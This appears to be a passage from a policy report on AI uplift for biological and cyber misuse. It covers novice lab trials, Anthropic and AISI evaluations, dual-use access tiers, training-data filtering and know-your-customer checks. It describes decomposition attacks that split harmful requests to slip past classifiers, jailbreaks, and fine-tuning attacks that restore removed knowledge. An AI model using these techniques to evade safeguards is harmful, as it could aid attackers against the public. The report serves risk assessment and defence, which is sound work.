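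Over the weeks, participants who used AI became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without AI became more convinced that the models would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The work was easier for the trial's participants than it would be for an attacker, because they didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks of half-days, and a determined attacker could keep trying for longer.

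### Why strong answers can yield weak results

Both 2026 studies gave novices access to o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or models closely related to it. The difference between the studies must therefore come mainly from the tasks and the people, not the choice of models.

Exam questions are already well formed, whereas a beginner at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues think this may account for part of the gap, since an expert can discard a wrong suggestion that a novice would follow. In the molecular cloning task, which involved assembling pieces of DNA, models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Two-fifths of them never uploaded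 a picture to the model. However, those who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so simply using it more isn't the remedy.

Another possibility is that hands-on work, rather than planning, held people back. Suppose, with invented figures, success requires a sound plan followed by three hands-on stages, and a beginner has a 40% chance of getting through each stage. With a perfect plan, the chance of finishing is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If people with only the internet find a sound plan 80% of the time, their chance of finishing is 5.1%. In a group of 77, that is a difference of one person. An exam or a written task would measure the whole improvement in planning, but a laboratory trial of this size could easily miss its effect.

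A lack of tacit knowledge is the usual explanation for failure in the hands-on stages, and Hong and colleagues suggest that video conveys such knowledge better than text. But the lack of a mentor seems to have mattered more at some stages than at others. The researchers had expected beginners to struggle with cell culture, because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI managed it. Beginners did much worse than expected at cloning and at producing the virus. A model that stopped getting DNA sequences wrong might remove an obstacle that had little to do with manual skill, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology-specific models make far fewer such errors.

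### Biologists with the models of 2026

The strongest models of 2026 have mostly been tested on paper, with trained people. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches "CB-1" if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. "CB-2" concerns new weapons, and in the company's current wording a model reaches it if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

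In its April 2026 system card, Anthropic describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but without weapons expertise, had 16 hours to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Markers checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview users also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. The even older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 in an earlier trial under slightly different conditions, which gives some idea of how much results vary in groups this small.

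The improvement is real, but no participant produced a complete, working protocol. A single critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure, so going from six or seven failures to four doesn't change the outcome. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out. A more worrying result is that Mythos Preview, working alone as an agent, averaged 4.0 failures across five runs. A biologist's doctorate added little to the model's own plan, which suggests that a less qualified person could have obtained a plan of similar quality.

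More than a dozen specialists explored catastrophic scenarios with Mythos Preview and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for the kind of rare insight a world-leading expert could offer. Several evaluators thought the model was most helpful in the areas the user knew least about. One cautioned that users may simply fail to spot its mistakes outside their own field, and a beginner would have this problem in every field.

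Anthropic became more worried over the summer. It releases its strongest model as Mythos to vetted organisations and, with tighter safeguards, as Fable to the public. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though not enough to reach CB-2. In August, it made a stronger claim about malicious users in general, writing in its announcement on biology safeguards that Fable 5 could give them capabilities "they could not find anywhere else."

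In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a more direct test of whether AI can substitute for specialist knowledge. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored marginally higher, but the markers couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Every team had the model, so the exercise doesn't measure how much the model helped, and five teams are too few to establish how often a generalist would match a specialist. Still, the gap between a trained biologist and a specialist looks easier for AI to close than the gap between a beginner and a trained biologist.

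Anthropic also asked its own STEM Fellows, who were not weapons specialists, to attempt a harmful design. The model contributed a good deal, but their plans were rated only marginally feasible because of significant gaps in the protocols and practical arrangements. The fellows said they needed their subject knowledge to ask useful questions.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 reports much larger time savings. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review that quotes the card, gives results from two exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth materials. In each, at least 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Markers estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility,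 and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but doubts that this kind of test would give warning of a sudden jump.

Anthropic has treated its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities without waiting for a trial to show that they do, and in its September card it still calls the question difficult to answer with full confidence. The restrictions on biology therefore rest on strong exam results, the help that trained people receive, and caution, rather than on a demonstration that a beginner can now make a weapon. Those can be sound reasons to restrict a model when the possible harm is catastrophic, but they don't measure how much more an unskilled person can do with AI.

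### Hacking tests

A hacking test can come much closer to the real act. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers short challenges and cyber ranges, which are practice networks where a model must link many steps together. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

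One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computing parts, so the failure is little evidence that industrial systems are safe from it.

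About a month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones and 3 of 10 at Cooling Tower, according to AISI results quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Performance rose with the amount of computation AISI allowed, up to the limit it set, so a failure within that limit doesn't mean that an attacker who paid for more computation would fail.

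AI models continued to improve during the rest of 2026. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks such as developing exploits, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports larger gains. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a benchmark of attack scenarios, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 89.6% on rediscovering known software flaws, up from 78.3%. With its safeguards removed, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored higher than Mythos 5.1 on both. Opus 5.5 was outside the restricted Mythos line, and in ordinary use its safeguards, rather than restricted access, kept those abilities from the public.

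These tests evaluated models without novice users. AISI's staff told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network, so the result doesn't show whether a beginner could have got that far. The ranges also had no active defenders. RAND's two studies only partly address the lack of novices, because the trial with real novices tested chatbots, and the later test of an agent imitated a novice instead of recruiting any. Together, the tests strongly suggest that agents have increased what the least skilled attackers can do against weakly defended systems, but they don't measure how many more beginners can now break in.

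AI has also increased what skilled people can do. Anthropic reported in June that security professionals at the first partners to use Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within weeks.

### Crimes as evidence

No trial can reproduce a real crime, in which the attackers want something and the victims have not agreed to take part. In the break-ins described earlier, at 14 companies and on more than 600 firewall devices, people with limited skill used AI against exposed or badly maintained systems. AISI's tests suggest that attacks on such systems would succeed.

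However, criminal cases have no comparison group. Unskilled attackers were using other people's tools to break into neglected computers long before AI, and nobody knows how many of their recent victims they would have reached without it. Investigators probably learn less about people who cover their tracks, so published cases may make AI-assisted criminals look less competent than they are. Failed attempts are also noticed less often than successful ones, which could make AI look more helpful than it is.

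A count of incidents therefore can't be converted into a measure of uplift. It is better evidence that a certain kind of person can carry out a certain kind of attack, and one clear case can establish that. The hacker who spent a few thousand dollars breaking into more than 100 companies' websites showed that such a campaign is affordable, but not that every beginner with the same money could repeat it.

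### Who gains in each study

The participants and the comparison determine what a result means for access restrictions.

| Evidence | Who did the work | Compared with | Whose ability it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Models alone | Virologists | Nobody's directly; it measures the model's knowledge |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, on paper | Novices with the internet | The floor, for planning and analysis |
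| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, in a laboratory | Novices with the internet | The floor, for practical work |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview protocol trial | Biologists with doctorates, on paper | Biologists with the internet or older models | Trained people outside their specialty |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 crop exercise | General biologists with AI | Specialists with AI | Whether AI can replace specialist knowledge |
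| AISI, cyber ranges | Models alone | Older models | The floor, if a novice can direct the model and get access |

Biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise fall between beginners and weapons specialists, and they may matter more than either group. They already have the bench skills that most beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial lacked, and they far outnumber weapons specialists. If AI gives them the missing specialist knowledge, the number of capable people could grow considerably even while beginners continue to fail. The disturbed loners discussed in the previous section would then be a less urgent worry than a trained scientist such as Bruce Ivins, the suspected anthrax mailer, or a group that recruits scientists, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

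Measuring how much AI helps experts is harder, because experts are scarce and a result such as "saved 13 days" depends on someone's guess at how long the work would have taken without AI. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an account by someone who helped run the Active Site trial, calls for researchers to start trying out new study designs for measuring this now.

### How quickly the results age

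Hong and colleagues published their eight-week trial six months after it ended. GPT-5 came out during the trial, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by the time the results appeared. By December 2026, the main evidence on beginners in the lab concerned models about a year and a half old.

A finding that AI gives beginners little or no help becomes outdated sooner than a finding of substantial help, because later models may help more. If a model gave beginners substantial help in 2025, a stronger one will probably help them at least as much, unless its safeguards prevent it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and they expect people to get better at using AI as well. The need for equipment, materials and time is likely to change more slowly.

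Biology experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, overestimated how many participants in the trial would succeed. They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were about half the first figure and a fifth of the second. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that if a future repeat found that AI made beginners five times as successful, the forecasters would associate this with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently thought that other obstacles, or a lack of willing attackers, would keep the risk from rising as much as the success rate. Their error about the trial is a reason for some caution about this forecast, but they were sensible to distinguish laboratory success from the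 risk of an outbreak.

GovAI recommends running new laboratory trials about every six months. It says the main obstacle is a lack of skilled staff to run them, more than a lack of money. Even at that pace, developers would often have replaced the tested models by the time the results came out. GovAI therefore also advises AI companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

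## Dual-use capabilities and the choice of what to restrict

A developer that adds safeguards before anyone has measured a model's uplift still has to decide which abilities to restrict. It could block everything to do with hacking or viruses, but programmers, doctors and students would lose a lot of harmless help. It could also judge each request by its wording, but people with opposite aims often ask for the same thing.

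### Why a request rarely reveals its purpose

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer to choose a target, but someone trying to make a virus that escapes the immune system also needs it to know what to change.

A model can look for clues in the rest of the conversation, but the user wrote those too and may have made them up. An attacker can also split a request the model would refuse into several that look like coursework, which Wybitul calls a decomposition attack.

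In computer security, whether an action is acceptable usually depends on permission. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans looking for flaws in a system without its owner's authorisation but allows the same work with it. A tester under contract with the owner can type the same command against the same server as a thief, so the command alone doesn't show whether the work is allowed.

Models are not yet good at weighing such cases for themselves. FedScoop reports that models taking Scale AI's DualChem exam did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, though the researchers had expected them to, and that the models' ratings of how serious a question was often differed from the experts'.

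### Three definitions of dual use

Under export-control law, an item is dual-use if it has both civil and military uses. The European Union applies this definition to goods, software and technology. The definition works reasonably well for a machine tool, which officials can put on a list and stop at a border. It suits AI badly, because whether a use is civil or military doesn't reliably show whether it is dangerous. For example, a criminal who locks a hospital's files for ransom is a civilian, while an army testing its own network is doing ordinary security work.

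Biologists have a narrower term, "dual use research of concern". The US government's 2012 policy used it for life-science research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm, for example to public health or agriculture. The policy covered 15 agents and toxins and seven types of experiment, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or a vaccine less effective. This definition usefully excludes minor harms, but it also leaves out hacking. And it applies to research projects, which an institution can review as a whole, whereas a model may receive only one question from a person who belongs to no institution.

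The broadest definition of "dual-use" covers anything that people could use for good or ill. Anthropic uses this definition for biology, and its examples show how closely beneficial and harmful uses can be connected. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

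This definition fits AI best because it applies in every field and depends on what people do with a capability, not on whether they are soldiers. But it is too broad to guide restrictions by itself, since it would also cover kitchen knives. It needs a requirement, like the one in the biological definition, that the possible harm be serious.

### Blocked, verified and open uses

OpenAI and Anthropic block some uses for everyone, unlock others for users they have checked, and leave the rest open. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page from before the company rebuilt its verification programme in October 2026, calls a use "prohibited" if people almost always do it maliciously and it has little or no defensive value. Uses it calls "high-risk dual use" have a legitimate defensive purpose, so the company blocks them by default but lets defenders apply for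 access.

Anthropic's current rules follow roughly this pattern:

| Rule | Computer security | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked for everyone | Extortion, mass destruction of data | Designing a biological weapon |
| Unlocked for verified users | Developing exploits, authorised penetration testing | Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology |
| Open to everyone | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws | Understanding symptoms, learning biology |

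Some uses remain prohibited even for verified customers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* prohibits denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose for every customer. OpenAI said in February 2026 that its trusted users could not create malware or carry out destructive tests. Anthropic, by contrast, lets some approved organisations develop offensive tools. A tool for simulating an attack may work much like malware, so the two companies could treat the same testing job differently.

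The open category also includes some ambiguous requests. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists finding vulnerabilities in your own source code among the things anyone may do. This lets ordinary programmers check their work without applying for access, but carries some risk that thieves will do the same with stolen code.

Safeguard classifiers make mistakes when they apply these categories to real requests, so Anthropic sets its biology classifier to block some requests that are very likely harmless but resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with this safety margin so wide that the model blocked nearly all biology requests. In August 2026 the company narrowed the margin, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Dual-use fields such as virology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the change mainly helped people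 whose requests should not have been blocked in the first place.

When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the user may still get an answer, because the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which has weaker biology skills. This compromise is useful when the danger depends on how capable the help is. It would make less sense when the danger is a single fact that the weaker model could also provide.

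### Tests for placing a capability

Five considerations matter most in deciding where a capability belongs.

- **Severity.** The more people an attack could harm, the stronger the case for restriction. Anthropic gives biology priority because the consequences could be so great and because cheaper DNA synthesis and standardised laboratory kits are making an attack more plausible.
- **Reversibility.** A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but it can't make stolen medical records private again. Nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread.
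- **Share of legitimate use.** Very few people have a good reason to write working ransomware, while many have a good reason to ask how ransomware gets into a network.
- **Availability elsewhere.** A restriction achieves little if people can get the same help from a search engine or another model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, point out that a model which merely looks up harmful information probably gives little uplift, since its user could have run the search.
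- **Defenders' needs.** Security teams often have to attack their own systems to find out what needs fixing. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason for offering them its most capable models while blocking most security work on the versions for the public.

These considerations can conflict, and an example with invented figures shows how to weigh them. Suppose people make a million requests a year for some capability, and ten come from attackers. Blocking the capability stops all ten attackers but costs legitimate users an average of $100 per request in lost work, or about $100 million. Verification stops five of the attackers and costs legitimate users $10 per request, or about $10 million. The table adds the damage from the remaining attackers to legitimate users' costs.

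| Expected damage per attacker who gets through | Open to all | Verified users only | Blocked for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10 million | $15 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | $100 million | $60 million | $100 million |
| $50 million | $500 million | $260 million | $100 million |

With these figures, open access is cheapest if each attacker would do less than $2 million of damage, verification is cheapest between $2 million and $18 million, and a complete block is cheapest above that.

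Severe or irreversible harm raises the damage figure. The availability of similar tools lowers it, because only the damage that the model adds should count. Blocking costs more when defenders need the capability, and the cost could be far more than $100 if a dangerous flaw goes unrepaired as a result. A high share of legitimate use doesn't by itself rule out a complete block. In this example, 99.999% of requests are legitimate, but a complete block is still the cheapest option when the damage is great enough.

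Real decisions are harder, especially in biology, where the damage figure depends on the small and unknown chance that a request contributes to a catastrophe. Two careful people's estimates of that chance could differ by a factor of a thousand. The calculation is more useful for identifying what they disagree about than for deciding what a developer should do.

Wybitul adds that verification is easiest to justify where a developer would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users lose nothing, because they can either accept the refusal as before or prove who they are. Requiring verification for something that used to be open does burden them. He estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries to a general-purpose model. The burden would be uneven, since a virologist might meet the rule many times a day and most other people never would.

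Wybitul would also divide broad subjects into parts, such as obtaining a pathogen, growing it and purifying it, and set a separate requirement for each. International controls on chemical weapons already do something similar by listing ingredients as well as finished weapons. He acknowledges that the method fails when every step of a harmful project is also needed for harmless work.

### Capability thresholds

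A weak model needs few of these restrictions, since it could do little damage even if it answered everything. Developers therefore set capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before stricter safeguards apply. They test new models against these thresholds, as Anthropic does with CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons.

A developer can act before proving that a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did when it applied precautionary protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that these included better defences against hackers, measures against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and systems to detect and refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI took a similar precaution that year by treating its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

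The drawback of such caution is that a model can stay restricted for a long time without anyone showing that it helps novices much, as has largely happened in biology.

Another weakness of thresholds is that a developer tests a model around the time of release, but users can later get more out of it with better software and more computing power. OpenAI saw this happen with hacking and concluded that safeguards "cannot wait for a single future threshold". It began safety training specific to computer security with GPT-5.2 and added safeguards with later models. These included GPT-5.4, which it classified as having "high" cyber capability.

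When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer must also decide who should have access to which functions. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 widely with safeguards, then trained a version called GPT-5.4-Cyber that refuses fewer requests and can analyse a compiled program without its source code. It offered that version first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Although the threshold was based on capability, OpenAI set the access rules according to how permissive each version was.

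### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous subject, so that there is nothing to unlock. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, small enough to train from scratch several times. Before training, a program searched the text for terms linked to dangerous biology. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training text. For the last phase of training, a milder version used a small classifier to keep some harmless documents that the strictest filter would have discarded. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

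They then tested the models on facts that experts had chosen as harmless stand-ins for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. On one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to reduce their general knowledge.

The main advantage of filtering was that it made the knowledge hard to put back. Attackers can usually undo other safeguards on an open-weight model with at most a few hundred steps of extra training. In the researchers' tests, the filtered models still resisted relearning the knowledge after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) related to biological threats.

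That training run took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, so the computing cost would not stop a determined attacker. Good training text may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the existing collection of stand-in questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. They also warn that other attacks might work better than the ones they tried.

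Filtering failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, because a filtered model could use it about as well as any other model. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented the model from using the passage. But none of the defences stopped an attack that combined extra training with supplied passages.

This is a serious limitation for agents that can search the web. Filtering protects best against users who don't know what to look for, and less well against those who can find the right papers but need help applying them. Filtering also probably suits biology better than hacking. Dangerous biological facts appear in a small share of documents, whereas finding security flaws requires the same understanding of code that programmers want a model to have.

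Removing dual-use knowledge from a model also removes it for vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers who run models on their own servers could keep this information in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. The model's ability to use information it is given, which is a weakness in an open-weight model, would then help the developer control access.

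### Hazardous data and biological design tools

Restricting datasets would make this kind of filtering harder to undo. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the text they had filtered out, and researchers must register to get the documents used in their attacks. Such limits work best for new or carefully assembled data. They can't do much about papers that thousands of people have already downloaded, although a well-organised collection may be more dangerous than the same papers scattered across journals.

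Data restrictions matter even more for *biological design tools*, specialised AI models that predict or propose proteins, genetic sequences and other biological structures. Many of them learn from sequences and measurements instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. A dataset linking particular genetic changes to how easily a virus spreads would be especially sensitive, because a tool trained on it could learn to design changes that help a virus spread. But vaccine researchers might want the same data to recognise a dangerous new strain.

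A design tool user's intent is often harder to guess than a chatbot user's, because the input may be only a string of letters representing a protein. Developers can't screen such input for suspicious wording, so they have to limit who can use the tool and what it will design.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biosecurity, has promoted *managed access* for such tools. This would apply something like Shevlane's structured access to the riskier tools, while low-risk ones could stay freely available.

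*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes measures that a developer could adapt to restrict access to dual-use capabilities. Applicants for access would submit a statement of intended use, much as universities require scientists to submit plans for dual-use research. The developer could also limit fine-tuning so that users can't add dangerous abilities after approval. A large company can afford to run such a system, but a university laboratory that built a protein tool with a small grant may have nobody to review applications. Publishing the weights may be its only way to share the work.

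### Four cases

Many companies pay outsiders to report security flaws, and some of these bug bounty hunters work for themselves. Their work is legitimate and helps defenders, but the same skills could do real damage, which is a reason to verify them before giving them access. Anthropic's policy explicitly allows testing within an authorised bounty programme, and individuals can apply for access that covers checking whether a flaw is real. Only organisations can get the level of access meant for developing exploits.

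This limit is hard to justify by the danger of the capability alone, since a bug bounty hunter may need an exploit to convince a company that a flaw matters. An employer is someone else who can be held responsible, but a permission limited to the systems named in a particular bounty programme might serve the same purpose.

A student's questions about how influenza spreads or why ventilation helps belong in the open category, because the answers are in standard textbooks and help people protect themselves. Detailed help with making a virus more transmissible would be dangerous enough to block for nearly everyone.

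Many questions fall in between. One stand-in question in the test O'Brien and colleagues used asks which mutations appeared when a bird flu virus became airborne in mammals. The test's makers considered it harmless enough to publish, and a student might meet the topic in a seminar. Wybitul's scheme could require a biosafety certificate, which few students have, for some material of this kind. Passing the question to a less capable model seems better, because the student gets help with the published science while the strongest model's skill at applying it stays restricted.

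Some hospital devices run software that the manufacturer no longer updates. The hospital needs to know which devices are exposed to attack and how to isolate them, and delay could endanger patients. But a working attack on one old pump may also work on the same model in other hospitals, and testing a device while a patient depends on it could harm the patient.

Most of the hospital's security work is defensive, so it needs verified access but not permission for every kind of attack. Anthropic takes this view of most critical infrastructure operators and doesn't give them its highest level of access merely because their systems are important. If the hospital needs someone to attempt a real break-in, it can hire a testing firm with its own approval. Basic advice on replacing passwords or separating old devices from the internet should need no approval, because the hospitals with the oldest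 equipment may also be the least able to complete an application.

A vaccine group may work with a pathogen that governments list as especially dangerous. Governments control who may hold these pathogens. The possible harm is extreme and perhaps irreversible, which is a reason to block access, but the group's purpose is to prevent that harm. It also has a laboratory, safety approvals and named staff that a supplier can check.

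Verified access fits this case, with limits on particular tasks. Help with growing a weakened strain for a vaccine may be justified, but help with making the pathogen resistant to existing vaccines would need a much stronger reason, and perhaps no one should get it. The wording of a ban also matters because it can cover legitimate work. Anthropic's policy on weapons prohibits modifying biological agents to "adjust or optimize" their virulence. Read literally, that would include weakening a virus to make a live vaccine, though the ban appears under a heading about weapons and is presumably not aimed at vaccine makers.

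Approval for the group shouldn't automatically cover everyone in the building or every project they might start. The government's case against Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines, illustrates the risk that a legitimate programme may employ someone dangerous. A supplier could limit access to the staff and experiments described in the application, and conduct another review if the group asked for help with a different pathogen.

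## Know-your-customer checks and what they can detect

A supplier that limits a capability to particular people and projects has to find out who is asking for it. Banks use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is, judge the risk of serving them and watch for misuse. AI companies have started to copy the practice. In April 2026, OpenAI gave "strong KYC and identity verification" as an example of the objective criteria it wanted to use to decide who gets its more advanced capabilities.

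*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a three-tier know-your-customer system for biological AI tools. It argues that screening requests by content works badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar checks by companies that supply computing power.

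### How banks check their customers

American banks' duties go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made them keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. Judge and Kashyap (2024) describe in *Anti-Money Laundering* how Congress kept adding to those duties, first to fight the drug trade and then to fight terrorism. Banks had long resisted having to investigate their customers, but they dropped their opposition after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

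The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard. Its Caribbean counterpart publishes the main rule as CFATF's *Recommendation 10*. Under this standard, a bank takes roughly seven steps:

1. It identifies the customer and checks the identity against reliable, independent documents or data.
2. It finds the *beneficial owner*, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the customer.
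3. It asks what the account is for and rates the risk. A company listed on a stock exchange may count as low-risk, and one with a strangely complicated ownership structure as high-risk.
4. It looks more closely at high-risk customers, for example by asking where their money came from or requiring a senior manager to approve the account.
5. It monitors the account and compares the transactions with what it knows about the customer.
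6. It reports suspicions to a national agency, the financial intelligence unit, without telling the customer.
7. It turns away or drops customers when it can't complete the checks.

### The same steps at an AI company

Customer identification carries over well to AI services. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual may have to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie. Someone who signs up on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

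Excluding people also carries over well, and much of the identity check's value comes from it. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of a malicious user's attempts, and the attempts are independent. If the user can return under a new email address after every ban, they have a better than even chance of success by the 14th attempt. A company that knows who the user is can stop them much earlier.

Identifying a company's owner is less useful to an AI supplier than to a bank, which wants to know who profits from the company. The supplier needs to know who is typing the requests. The owner of a security firm may never use the model, while a contractor uses it every day. The supplier therefore has to check individual users as well as the people who control the firm.

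Banks' methods for rating customers' risk transfer poorly to AI companies, at least in biology. Banks have seen many money launderers and can look for patterns in what they did. AI companies have no comparable record of people who used a model to make a biological weapon, so they have little basis for judging which virologists are riskier than others. They may fall back on nationality or an employer's prestige, which are easy to check but may be poor indicators of danger. AI companies have more cases to learn from in computer security.

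An AI company can monitor whole conversations, whereas a bank sees only sums and dates, but conversations are harder to interpret. Criminals used to split up large payments to stay below the reporting threshold, until Congress banned the practice. Wybitul's decomposition attack, in which a user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking ones, is similar. A bank can catch split payments by adding them up, but an AI company has to work out that several reasonable questions belong to one harmful project. A bank may also be able to freeze money after it notices something wrong, while an AI company can't take back an answer.

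Reporting is the step for which AI companies have the least existing infrastructure. A financial intelligence unit receives reports from many banks and can combine them. An AI company can tell the police about a user, but no established agency collects reports of suspicious requests from all AI companies. Someone could split a project across models from several companies without any of them seeing the whole.

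### Identity, affiliation, authorisation and intent

A passport shows who someone is, but not whom they work for, whether anyone has allowed them to do a particular job, or what they plan to do with the result. A supplier needs different evidence for each of these.

| Question | Possible evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: who is this? | Passport and live selfie | Everything about the person's work and purpose |
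| Affiliation: do they belong to this organisation? | Work email address, confirmation from the employer | Whether the employer knows about the project, and whether the person has since left |
| Authorisation: may they do this task? | Contract naming the systems to test, laboratory's safety approval | Whether they will stay within the permission |
| Intent: what will they do with the answer? | Only indirect signs, such as past conduct | Most of what matters |

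For a penetration tester, authorisation is the most informative of these. FATF's standard similarly requires a bank to verify that anyone who claims to act for a customer has the authority to do so. The items on Anthropic's list for organisations, a registration number and somebody's photo ID, don't establish this authority by themselves, since company registration numbers are often public. A supplier could confirm it by contacting the organisation through an address the supplier had found independently.

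No document proves what a customer intends to do. Bruce Ivins, the suspected anthrax mailer, could have shown genuine proof of his identity, his job at a US Army laboratory and his permission to work with anthrax.

Know-your-customer checks can reveal when customers' activity doesn't match what they said they would do. Suppose a firm gets access to an AI model to test hospital networks, and someone then uses its account to look for flaws in a bank's login page. The firm may have a new client, but the supplier now has a reason to ask for the contract. The checks are much weaker against someone whose harmful requests fit their stated job, such as a vaccine researcher who asks about immune escape. They may still deter people who don't want their name attached to their requests.

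### Results in finance

Banks have used these methods long enough for researchers to study whether they work. These methods are expensive. Judge and Kashyap cite a survey that put worldwide spending on financial crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022, up from $214 billion two years earlier.

Anti-money-laundering policy recovers little criminal money compared with what it costs. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures, about $3 billion intercepted each year out of an estimated $3 trillion. Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and the findings can't be definitive. Judge and Kashyap cite somewhat higher estimates of 0.2% from the United Nations and 1.1% from Europol,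 the EU's police agency.

Judge and Kashyap point out that the share recovered is a poor measure of success, because a system that deterred most criminals would have little left to seize. But if the checks deterred people, laundering should have become rarer or more expensive. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) found no evidence of either. *Is the UK's anti-money laundering regime "worth the candle"?* (Sproat, 2023) similarly concluded that Britain's rules cost billions of pounds without significantly reducing drug trafficking or the revenue of organised crime.

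The results are poor partly because banks often don't carry out the checks as intended. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, and used them to request accounts at internationally connected banks worldwide. Some of the companies looked like risks for corruption or terrorist financing and others looked harmless, but across thousands of emails the banks treated them almost alike. The amount of money a company offered also made little difference, which suggests that staff were following a routine instead of weighing the risk. Staff at an AI company could do the same once they have thousands of applications to process.

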